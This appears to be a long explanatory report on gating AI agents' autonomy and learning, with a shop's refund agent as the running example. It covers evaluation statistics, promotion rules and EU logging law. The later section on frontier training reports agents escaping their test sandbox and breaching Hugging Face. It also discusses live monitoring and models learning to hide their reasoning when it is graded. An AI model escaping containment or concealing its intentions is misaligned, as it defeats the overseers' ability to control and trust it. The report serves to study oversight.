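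With FeedbackGPT, 58.4% of feedback messages referred to the user's goal, up from 32.5%, and 90.6% gave specific changes to make, up from 65.9%. The share that was clearly worded rose from 77.6% to 84.9%, but with only 20 participants that increase could easily be chance. Messages also became more than twice as long. Participants did not rate the finished texts as noticeably better, and nine of them felt that they still carried the burden of giving the right feedback.

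The study tested a small group of volunteers on one kind of task and measured the quality of their feedback, not whether a system improved by learning from it. Staff who check refunds also have a written policy, so they may find it easier to explain what is wrong. Still, the biggest gains were in the areas where an interface can help directly. A review screen that lets staff click on the faulty step and pick a reason would probably produce better records than an empty comment box.

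### Learning from choices the component didn't make

A log contains results only for the actions a component took. If the component refuses a claim, nobody finds out how a refund would have turned out. Agarwal and colleagues call this partial feedback. They contrast it with labelling images, where the label "cat" shows whether any guess would have been right. A staff correction is close to a label for the refund component, but a dispute or a repeat order only gives information about the action the component took.

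The Decision Service, a system from Microsoft Research, is an early example of logging designed for learning. It made some choices at random and recorded four things about every choice: what the system knew, what it did, how well that turned out, and how likely it had been to choose that action. The MSN news site used it to choose its top stories. In a two-week test on one part of the homepage, readers clicked over 25% more often than they did with the editors' ordering.

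The four items allow an analyst to estimate how a new version would have done without running it. The standard formula is the inverse propensity estimate ("propensity" means the probability of the choice):

V = (1/n) × Σ r × π(a|x) / p

- V is the estimated average result of the new version.
- n is the number of decisions in the log, and Σ means adding up the terms for all of them.
- x is the context, meaning what the old component knew, such as the message and the order.
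- a is the action that the old component took.
- r is the reward, here 1 if the decision turned out well and 0 if it didn't.
- π(a|x) is the probability that the new version would take action a in context x.
- p is the probability with which the old component chose action a.

Suppose the old component refunded 20 of 100 claims, chosen at random, and 15 of those refunds turned out well. The shop wants to know what would happen if it always refunded. The 80 refused claims add nothing to the estimate, because the new version would never refuse and π(a|x) is therefore 0. For each refund, π(a|x) is 1 and p is 0.2, so each of the 15 good refunds counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is 15 × 5 / 100 = 0.75. With only 20 refunds, chance alone could easily shift that figure by 0.1 in either direction.

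The same log can also be used for other versions. If 20 of the 80 refusals turned out well, the estimate for a component that always refuses is 20/0.8/100 = 0.25.

In this example the formula gives the same answer as simply dividing 15 by 20. The probabilities start to matter when the old component favoured some claims over others:

| Claims | Number | Probability of a refund | Refunds | Good refunds | Good refunds divided by probability |
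|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 36 | 45 |
| Large | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 20 |

Of the 50 refunds, 40 turned out well, but that 80% rate overestimates how often always refunding would succeed, because most of the refunds were for small claims, which were usually valid. The component rarely refunded large claims, so the formula gives more weight to the ones it did refund, which lowers the estimate to (45 + 20)/100 = 0.65.

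### When the estimate is impossible

If the old component never refunded anything, the log contains no evidence about refunds. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that the formula is then no longer guaranteed to be right on average. This failure is easy to miss because the program won't necessarily report an error. If we evaluate a policy of always refunding, π(a|x) is 0 for every logged action, since they are all refusals, and the program returns an estimate of 0. That looks like a terrible result, but the policy's actual value is unknown.

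A component with a fixed rule has much the same problem. If it refunds every claim under €20 and refuses the rest, its log contains no evidence of what refunding a €200 claim would do. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) partly addresses this by comparing cases close to the boundary. Claims of €19.90 and €20.10 are probably alike, so the difference in their results can help estimate the effect of refunding claims of around €20. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) instead try the actions missing from the log and use the log for everything else.

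The Decision Service's simplest method for trying out different actions is to choose at random with a small probability and otherwise follow the usual rule. If the refund component had four possible actions and chose among them at random 20% of the time, it would take its usual action with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05. Refusing valid claims at random would be unfair to customers, so a shop should probably randomise only where either choice is defensible, such as whether to ask for a photo of the damage on a €10 claim.

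The formula also requires a record of the probabilities. Without one, an analyst in the example with small and large claims who knew only that the component had refunded half of the 100 claims might assume an even chance for each and get 40/0.5/100 = 0.80 instead of 0.65. Analysts can sometimes reconstruct missing probabilities, but only if the log includes everything that affected the choice. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a pilot with 23 sessions that estimated them from logged data about each user and turn, but it does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run results.

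The log must also pair each probability with the action the system chose. Editors at MSN sometimes overrode the system's choice of story, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that a typical log would record only the override. They simulated this by changing 10% of the actions in their training data. Performance estimated in training then differed from performance in testing by a factor of three, whereas the two stayed within 5% of each other with correct data. If staff change a refund from €40 to €15, the log must keep the €40 and its probability, and store the €15 separately as a correction.

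Language models add another difficulty because the "action" may be a whole paragraph. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to compute these probabilities for open-ended answers in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. When they compared a model with a copy of itself, π(a|x)/p should always have been 1, but the ratios were so uneven that the estimate was only as precise as one from about a quarter of the data. They think the method may still work for short outputs and choices between tools. A refund component that picks one of four actions is therefore a much better candidate than one that writes free-form letters.

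### Why long runs defeat the method

When a run includes several choices, the ratios multiply. Suppose the old agent makes ten choices in a run, each between two equally likely options, and the new version would always pick the first. The old agent picks the first option all ten times with probability 1/1,024. Only about one run in 1,024 is therefore useful for judging the new version, and that run gets a weight of 1,024. In a log of 2,000 runs, the estimate would depend on about two of them.

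Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the squared error can grow as 2 to the power of the number of steps. For the 50-step runs that coding agents often make, that factor is about a quadrillion.

They also show that the calculation is shorter when a new version changes only some of the steps. If it changes three, the ratios for the others are all 1, leaving only three to multiply. This is another reason to record components separately. A shop that changes only its refund decision can apply the formula to that decision alone, even if the full run has ten steps.

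### Replay, parallel running and randomised comparison

When the agent makes a single decision, replay is a good substitute for logged probabilities. An engineer gives the new version the stored message, order and policy for a few hundred old claims, and staff judge its decisions. The shop doesn't need probabilities because the new version makes new decisions, so there is no need to reweight the old ones.

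Replaying old logs to test a new version of an agent is much less reliable for a long run, because each action affects what happens next. If the new version asks the customer for a photo, the log won't contain a reply. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly runs diverge by stopping a coding agent partway through, rebuilding the software environment as it stood at that point, and letting either the same model or a different one continue. When a different model took over at the 30% point, only 3% to 8% of the original run's remaining steps matched before the two runs diverged. An evaluator that relied on old logs was also wrong on all five predictions that involved a success.

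Five is a very small number, and the two models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, so the study is better evidence that runs diverge than that replay picks the wrong model. It also shows why an engineer should rerun the old version alongside the new one, because with one of the two models, more than 90% of reruns by the same model departed from the original, even with randomness switched off. Gonuguntla's remedy, continuing the run live from a chosen step, works well for code because a computer can rebuild the files, but it can't restore a customer's patience.

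A person or a model also has to judge the replayed decisions. Landesberg and Narayan suggest having a language model score most of them and correcting its scores against a small sample with expert labels. With labels for 5% of nearly 5,000 prompts, their method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. Those labels came from GPT-5, a stronger model, rather than human experts, so the result shows that a weaker model can imitate GPT-5's judgments, but not that either model agrees with people. Landesberg and Narayan advise checking the correction again for every new version. In their test, this check caught a deliberately unhelpful system whose scores were too high.

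Other methods still try to use old data for evaluation. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) matches a new model's answers by meaning to an older model's human-labelled answers, so it does not need probabilities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning a simulator from the logs and running the new agent inside it. A simulator of refund customers would be least reliable for situations that the old component never created.

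In parallel running, the old and new versions receive each live claim at the same time and decide it separately, but only the old version's decision takes effect. If the two agree on 940 of 1,000 claims, staff need to review only the other 60 to see which version was better. The shop must make sure that the new version can't reach the real payment service. Parallel running shows how the new version handles current claims, including kinds that no stored case covers. It can't show how customers would have reacted to the new version's 60 different decisions, and after the first difference in a longer conversation it has the same weakness as replay.

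To measure the effect on customers, the shop needs a randomised comparison, in which each claim goes to one of the versions at random and both versions act for real. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such tests for a social chat product. Its developers typically gave each version 10% of traffic and compared results over a week. In one case, a model trained to predict people's preferences favoured the new version's answers in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual range. But in the live test, the new version attracted almost no extra users, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had trained it too hard to score well with the preference model.

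Engagement over one week would be a poor measure for refunds, since customers like being overpaid and disputes take longer than that to arrive. Randomised comparisons also need a lot of cases. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% correct decisions, a shop needs about 1,100 claims for each version. If it settles 200 claims a day and gives each version 10% of them, the test takes 55 days, plus the wait for disputes. Splitting all the claims evenly would cut the 55 days to 11. The same number of customers would get the new version's decisions, but the shop would have less time to notice a fault and stop the test.

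## Proposed conditions for giving a component more autonomy or learning

A comparison can show that one version of the refund component makes fewer mistakes than another, but the shop still has to decide whether either version should pay customers without approval. A gate is a condition, set in advance, that a component must meet before it gets more autonomy or moves to a higher stage of learning. Without a gate, a manager who has approved hundreds of correct refunds in a row may let the component issue them without approval just because the manager is tired of checking.

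Several groups have proposed conditions for giving AI agents more autonomy or learning. Some groups count how often people correct the agent, some ask for proof that it finished each task, and OpenAI wants a written argument that the next step is safe.

### The Digital Apprentice rule

Weber and Taneja propose the most exact conditions. Their Digital Apprentice design grants autonomy for each skill separately, such as deciding refunds for damaged goods. In the first stage, observation, the component watches how staff handle claims and produces nothing. After a set number of sessions, a person can authorise it to enter the sandbox tier, where it writes decisions and staff review each one before it takes effect. In the draft tier, it prepares refunds that are ready to pay, and staff approve each one before payment. In the autonomous tier, it pays refunds under continuous monitoring, and staff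 step in only for exceptions.

To decide whether a skill can move up from the sandbox or draft tier, Weber and Taneja divide its outputs into equal-sized, non-overlapping windows. They compute each window's correction rate, ρ, the share of outputs that staff had to correct.

The skill moves up one tier if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its correction rate in the current window, t, is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(t) < ρ(t − 3).
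- Its correction rate is no higher than a threshold: ρ(t) ≤ τ.
- If the shop has a validated way to score quality, a set share of the window's outputs reach an acceptable score.
- A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has a record of it.

The system demotes a skill automatically when the correction rate exceeds a separate limit, or when new cases look too different from the component's earlier cases. The skill must then meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation before it can return to the higher level. This asymmetry makes sense for refunds because an unnecessary demotion takes some staff time, while an unjustified promotion costs money that the shop may not get back.

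### A refund component near the threshold

Suppose the shop uses windows of 50 refunds and a correction-rate threshold of 8%. Over four windows, staff correct 12, 9, 6 and 3 refunds, so the correction rate falls from 24% to 6%. The last rate is below both the threshold and the rate three windows earlier. If the quality score also passes, the manager may promote the component.

But three corrections in 50 refunds is weak evidence. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out which true rates are compatible with a small sample:

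(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of refunds, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 50, this gives (0.098 ± 0.076)/1.077, or about 2% to 16%. The true correction rate could therefore be twice the threshold. Even a window with no corrections would only show that the rate is probably below about 7%.

Repeated checks make this worse, because a shop that keeps checking until a component passes will eventually promote a bad one. A component that truly needs correction in 12% of cases and never improves has a 22% chance of meeting both conditions on the correction rate by luck in any given window. Over three consecutive windows, it has a 52% chance of meeting them at least once.

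A larger sample would narrow the interval, and collecting one adds little work in the draft tier because staff already approve every refund there. If the observed rate stayed at 6%, the shop would need about 700 refunds before the top of the interval fell below 8%. At 200 claims a day, that takes four days. The shop should also set the sample size beforehand, so that it can't stop when the rate happens to be low.

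The improvement condition also means that a component that needs no corrections from the start cannot pass unless it gets worse and then recovers, because corrections cannot fall below zero. A shop could avoid this by waiving the condition when the whole interval is already below the threshold.

### Rare and serious errors

The correction rate counts a refund that is €1 too high the same as a €900 refund to a fraudster. A shop that cares about the €900 refund needs much more evidence and a separate limit for serious errors.

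If a component makes a serious error with probability p in each run, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the shop needs 2,995 runs without a serious error, the point at which 0.999^n falls to 0.05. If one serious error occurs, the total rises to more than 4,700. A component that makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 claims still has about a 60% chance of getting through a window of 50 claims without one.

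The shop could collect 3,000 runs in 15 days, but the calculation assumes that someone would notice every serious error and that the component would not change during the test. Learning from corrections would change it, so the shop should freeze the component's memory until the test ends.

Some actions could do too much harm for an agent to learn from even one error. In the ExxonMobil method that Zheng and colleagues describe, reviewers therefore consider consequences as well as performance. They choose an agent's permitted level of autonomy by weighing the possible harm, whether anyone can undo it, and who would answer for it. At the middle level, an agent may act only if a person approves, the action can be reversed, or other measures limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues count saving a change to a version-controlled code repository as reversible, but not sending control commands to a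 chemical process. They expect most of the company's agents to stay at the middle level or below.

Weber and Taneja's rule contains no such question. A component that sends apology letters could therefore face the same threshold as one that pays refunds, unless the manager who authorises the promotion considers the difference.

### Reviewers who stop checking

A low correction rate may also mean that nobody is looking carefully. Staff who have approved 200 good refunds in a row are likely to read the next one less closely, and every mistake they miss makes the component look better. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness, which research on human use of automation had documented long before AI agents. They recommend monitoring reviewers' attention with "periodic seeded checks", in which the shop plants known errors among the real outputs.

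Planted errors also let the shop correct its estimate of the error rate. Suppose it plants 40 wrong refunds and staff catch 24 of them, or 60%. If staff catch real mistakes at the same rate, a 6% correction rate implies a true error rate of 0.06/0.6 = 10%, which is above the 8% threshold. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 45% to 74%. That uncertainty alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 13%.

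The method works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Staff will catch a €4,000 refund for a lamp more easily than a €40 refund that should have been €15. The shop also has to mark planted cases in its records, or they will count as the component's own mistakes. And it must keep planted refunds from reaching the payment service if staff approve them.

The problem is harder in the autonomous tier because staff no longer review each refund. Corrections will then become rare even if the component makes many mistakes, so a demotion rule based on the correction rate may never fire. The shop therefore has to keep reviewing a random sample. If the component settles 200 claims a day and staff check 5% of them, they need five days to fill a window of 50 checked claims. The component settles 1,000 claims in that time.

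*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) suggests adjusting autonomy more gradually with an error budget, an idea from running large websites. For example, the shop might accept 60 wrong refunds a month. If it has found 45 by the tenth, it could cut the component's limit from €50 to €20 for the rest of the month. This responds to errors faster than a change of tier, but it also depends on someone finding them.

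### Learning from corrections in two phases

Weber and Taneja also propose conditions for learning. In the first phase, the system stores each correction as a pair of answers, one better and one worse, and retrieves relevant pairs when it handles new cases. The component's behaviour can change within hours, as at stage 2 on the scale of learning. In the second phase, which corresponds to stage 4, a training process uses the accumulated pairs to update the model itself. Training may start only when there are enough pairs and the pattern in them is statistically significant. A quality check then rejects any update that makes the scores worse.

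The order is sensible because it starts with the change that is easier to undo. However, Weber and Taneja leave the thresholds for entering the second phase to future work, even though that phase is harder to undo.

They also state that every update is traceable to a human correction or an observed human decision, but this is hard to reconcile with how the system uses drafts. It writes several for each case, has a scorer such as a language model rank them, and stores pairs from that ranking. In the pilot, each of these automatic pairs had a weight of 0.35, against 1 for a human correction. If the refund component wrote four drafts per claim, the three rejected drafts would produce pairs with a combined weight of 1.05, slightly more than a correction by a member of staff. If the scorer favoured generous refunds, the component could learn to favour them too. The system labels each pair with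 its origin, so a shop can choose to train on human corrections alone.

The pilot offers little support for any of this. It used a public collection of text about one profession's methods. One language model wrote answers, and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical. Answers based on plain retrieval from the collection averaged 0.717. Picking the best of several drafts raised the average to 0.780, combining drafts raised it to 0.803, and guidance built from the professional's own methods raised it to 0.957. When the topic changed, the average fell to 0.930, and switching technique restored it to 0.957.

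Part of the rise is expected because the same model picked the best drafts and scored the answers. The highest of several scores will be above average even if the scores don't measure quality. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests. More importantly, the pilot tested neither the promotion rule nor learning from corrections, because no skill changed tier and the scores date from before any person had corrected an answer.

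### Soei's levels for coding agents

Khan and K S base their gates on proof that the agent finished what it claims to have finished. They propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents, each for a given class of task:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | Apply every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files | Approve its work | Records that separate requested changes from completed ones, and a report of how much work has no check behind it |
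| L2 | Edit files and hand them back without approval at each step | Review only unverified or disputed work | A check or a warning for every task marked as done, little unchecked work, and no passwords or keys in the records |
| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work | Audit samples | A record of exactly which file versions passed between agents, and checks behind at least 95% of the tasks marked as done |
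| L4 | Merge and release software within a policy | Set the policy and review the audit | Signed records of origin, results that pass independent tests, a log that supports replay, and automatic demotion |

The 95% is a proposed target, and Khan and K S measured 42% in their own trial. They caution that "verified" means only that a check ran after the last edit. Their prototype can't yet tell whether the check passed, so it counts a failed test as proof. By their own assessment, the prototype supports only L1 for now.

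For refunds, this kind of gate would catch a component that reports a payment it never made, because the provider's confirmation would be missing. It would not catch that the €40 refund for the cracked lamp was too large, because the provider confirmed that payment. A correction rate can reflect that error, since a reviewer can see that €40 is too much, but the reviewer may not notice when a payment was never made. A shop would benefit from using both.

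Khan and K S argue that records have to exist before an agent gets more autonomy because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. If the shop starts logging permissions in June, it can't find out how many of May's refunds exceeded the component's limit. That is a good argument for recording early, and any gate that counts corrections or checks needs records. But it isn't evidence that agents that pass such a gate fail less often than agents that never had to pass one.

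### AWS's maturity levels

AWS's guidance for customers who build agents includes two scales, each from 1 to 5, for grading an organisation's practices. The scale in *Agent cognition* covers how agents reason and improve, and the one in *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* covers records.

| Level | Feedback and changes | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No feedback, and staff edit prompts directly in the live system | Only technical measurements, such as response times |
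| 2 | Some feedback, and periodic checks against a few standard cases | Traces of the main workflows |
| 3 | Feedback on single actions, tasks and whole sessions, stored with the task's record, and tests on representative tasks | Traces that follow a request from agent to agent, and a baseline of normal behaviour |
| 4 | Automated prompt improvements, which teams test offline and release gradually | Alerts for different kinds of drift, and audit trails that nobody can alter |
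| 5 | Results continuously tune prompts, retrieval and the choice of model | Automatic repair of known faults, and records that feed back into the agent's configuration |

The AWS scales support the idea that records come before learning, since automated improvement appears only at level 4, after traces and structured feedback. But AWS does not present the levels as conditions for more autonomy, so a company at level 2 could still let an agent pay refunds by itself. The scales also place unalterable audit trails at level 4, which is questionable for a shop, since it would want them from the first day a component pays customers without approval.

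AWS says teams should test changes offline instead of letting an agent modify itself as it runs. Weber and Taneja's memory system appears to break this rule, because a correction can affect other cases within hours without being tested. AWS refers to prompts and configuration rather than memories, but a memory entry reaches the model in much the same way as a line in its prompt.

Which of them is right probably depends on the tier. In the draft tier, staff see every decision before it takes effect, so a bad entry mostly wastes their time, while in the autonomous tier it costs the shop money. A shop could let new entries take effect at once while staff approve every refund. Once the component approves refunds itself, the shop could hold back each new entry until the component has replayed a few hundred old claims with it.

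### OpenAI's proposal for frontier training

The strictest conditions concern stage 4 and come from OpenAI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models in existence. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding successful attempts.

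Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't reach the internet during training, and support this with the network's design and the results of attempts to break out. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it recognises how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

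According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them, and monitoring runs live with a system that misses few harmful actions. An urgent alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm. The software that grades the model's attempts should not see its written reasoning, since rewards based on that reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions, making the record less reliable.

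IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from a Chinese technology site, describes other guidelines, including a review in which several senior managers can each veto a training run. Those responsible for training answer for its safety in their performance reviews. A run should pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading another model. Without this record of provenance, an error could pass from one model to the next and nobody could trace it.

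OpenAI has tested its monitoring, so there is evidence for part of this. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how the company replayed its records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had happened, so this result is weaker evidence than a success on an unfamiliar incident. Better evidence came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the monitoring did not prevent the breach.

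OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. This resembles Weber and Taneja's demotion and return, except that people made the decision and did not use a correction rate.

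OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research later found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from there to public release.

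The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his objections is that developers should also count attempts that failed or that the model abandoned as incidents, because a record of successful breaches alone would understate the danger. Similarly, if the refund component requests a €900 refund and its permission limit blocks the payment, the request is still a reason to delay promotion.

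### The conditions stage by stage

The table matches these requirements to the five stages of learning. Soei's levels and the Digital Apprentice tiers govern autonomy, so they could apply at any stage. The table lists them at the stage where they first become relevant.

| Stage | What the proposals demand | Argued or tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing changes | Few corrections and a person's authorisation before the component acts alone (Weber and Taneja); checks behind completed tasks (Khan and K S) | Argued. Khan and K S tested their record-keeping, but not whether the levels reduce failures |
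| 1: people change the prompt, rules or code | Traces, stored feedback and offline tests before release (AWS) | Argued |
| 2: the component keeps a memory | Corrections stored with their origin, in a form that staff can remove (Weber and Taneja) | Argued. The pilot did not test learning from corrections |
| 3: software changes prompts, tools or code | Offline tests on representative tasks, then gradual release (AWS) | Argued |
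| 4: training changes the model's weights | Enough significant corrections and a check on each update (Weber and Taneja); a safety case, live monitoring, protected transcripts and automatic pauses (OpenAI) | Mostly argued. OpenAI tested monitoring on one replayed incident, and it caught one new breach |

Monitoring at stage 4 is the only requirement that has been tested in practice, and that test measured how fast OpenAI noticed a problem. No source in the table compared components that had passed a gate with similar components that had not.

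### Whether higher maturity means fewer failures

A maturity model would be more convincing if organisations at higher levels had fewer failures. Telukunta and colleagues reviewed several such models for AI agents and found that they measure whether an organisation has certain processes and how widely it uses them. One of them, the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, links higher maturity to fewer risk incidents, but the evidence comes from a simulation, whose designers decide how much each control helps. The result can therefore show that their assumptions are consistent, but not that the controls work in real companies.

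Telukunta and colleagues then built their own five-level model, in which an organisation's weakest area counts most towards its score. When they scored 35 real deployments from public information, all 35 fell in the lowest band. This may reflect the state of the industry, or only that companies rarely publish details of their internal controls. Because no deployment scored higher, the results can't show whether higher levels bring fewer failures.

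A study with more varied companies would also have to account for companies with better records finding more of their own mistakes. Suppose one shop makes 40 wrong refunds in a month and finds 30 of them in its reviews, while a shop with poor records makes 60 and hears about only 5, from angry customers. The first shop would report six times as many failures despite making fewer. A fair comparison would need someone to judge the same kind of random sample at both shops. It would also have to consider that a company with careful records probably has careful engineers, who might have built a more reliable component without any maturity model.

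## What laws and standards require to be recorded

None of the gates described so far is law, so a company can ignore them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes logs compulsory for some AI systems, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The requirement depends on a system's purpose, not on how much it may do without a person's approval.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

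The EU AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems and has no separate category for agents. An agent is generally high-risk if its intended purpose falls into one of eight listed areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The refund component is probably not high-risk, since refunds for lamps aren't on the list. But suppose the shop adds a component that uses credit records to decide whether customers may pay in instalments. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* lists credit scoring among the uses that make an agent high-risk, along with filtering job applications and triaging emergency calls. The instalment component would therefore need logs even if staff made every final decision, while the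 refund component could pay out thousands of euros a day unattended without any such legal requirement.

Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 support this reading. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the guidelines explain that human involvement can't remove a system's high-risk status because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, but Help Net Security considers this exemption hard to claim for an agent that acts on its own results.

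The draft guidelines also treat connected agents as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The shop couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the credit check and the decision between two components. If the instalment component used the refund component's notes on a customer's past claims, both might fall under the rules.

The logging duties don't apply yet. A law called the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for the eight listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* says the Act will cover systems already in service on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the shop launched its instalment component in November 2027, the component might never need logs under the Act, and the shop would have a reason not to redesign it.

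### What Article 12 requires and what it leaves open

Under *Article 12*, as published online by the European Commission, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. Manual notes by staff are therefore not enough, and the duty covers every new version until the company retires the system.

The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes, as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*:

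- Identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", which is roughly an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose.
- Helping the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to monitor it after release.
- Helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

A shop that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

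Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after release by systematically collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life, and to use that data to check that the system still complies with the Act. For example, a company that sells an instalment component might ask shops how many approved customers failed to pay. This is the closest the logging rules come to requiring feedback, but a provider could comply using overall figures, without ever linking a correction to the step that caused the mistake.

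Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the instalment component runs on the seller's servers, the seller may hold all the logs, so the shop should secure access in its contract. Six months may also be too short. If a customer discovers after eight months that the shop wrongly refused her instalments, the log could already be deleted.

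The Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a street with a list of suspects. These logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for the instalment component. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, suggests logging each output with its context, identifying the datasets used, and keeping enough information to reconstruct how the model was made. The Act doesn't oblige companies to follow this advice.

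The Act doesn't explicitly require tamper-evident logs either. The Help Net Security article, whose writer is building a tool that signs and chains agents' log entries, argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. That goes too far, because an editable log that matches the payment provider's statement still supports the shop's account. But a regulator would have good reason to doubt an editable log with nothing to compare it against.

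### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill these gaps. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each European standard written for the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a listed standard are then presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that the first standard to reach this point was about quality management, not logging.

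Two logging standards are forthcoming: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logs, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that relates logging to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), an official data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both as under development in July. *Artificial intelligence* (DIN), a project page from Germany's standards body, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the international text is finished or nearly so, but it describes the European version as a final draft.

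CEN expects to publish the European versions in May and June 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible for the AI standards, adopted a temporary procedure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if the consultation result is positive. They would then address any comments in the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, its first edition could contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

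CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, leaves many logging decisions to the company, which has to choose which events to log according to risk and justify its criteria. A log entry can include a time, a source, an event type code, the data itself and a severity rating. One example of an event is a user overriding the system, so a staff correction to a refund could be logged. The draft lists checking for tampering among the things that logging "can include".

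The introduction to that draft also points out that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. This is a difficulty for the idea that records must come first. The shop might not realise that it needs to record memory entries until one of them has caused a bad refund. This is a good argument for a period of supervised use, so that staff can find gaps in the log before the component pays anyone by itself.

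CEN's *prEN 18229-1* is more demanding in some respects. It defines traceability in terms of the Act, as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A list of outputs wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't identify the version. If a possible harm is irreversible, the company must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause, which may take much longer than six months. The draft also defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen, such as a staff approval that never arrives.

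### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore's guidance deals more directly with autonomy. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), announces recommendations by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, for organisations that deploy agents. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the four steps as assessing risks and limiting an agent's powers, making people accountable at critical points, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and informing and training users.

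The shop would first limit the refund component to paying at most €50, then choose which payments need a person's approval. IMDA gives payments as an example of what agents can do without direct human involvement. It also warns that people tend to trust a system too much after it has performed reliably, Computer Weekly reports.

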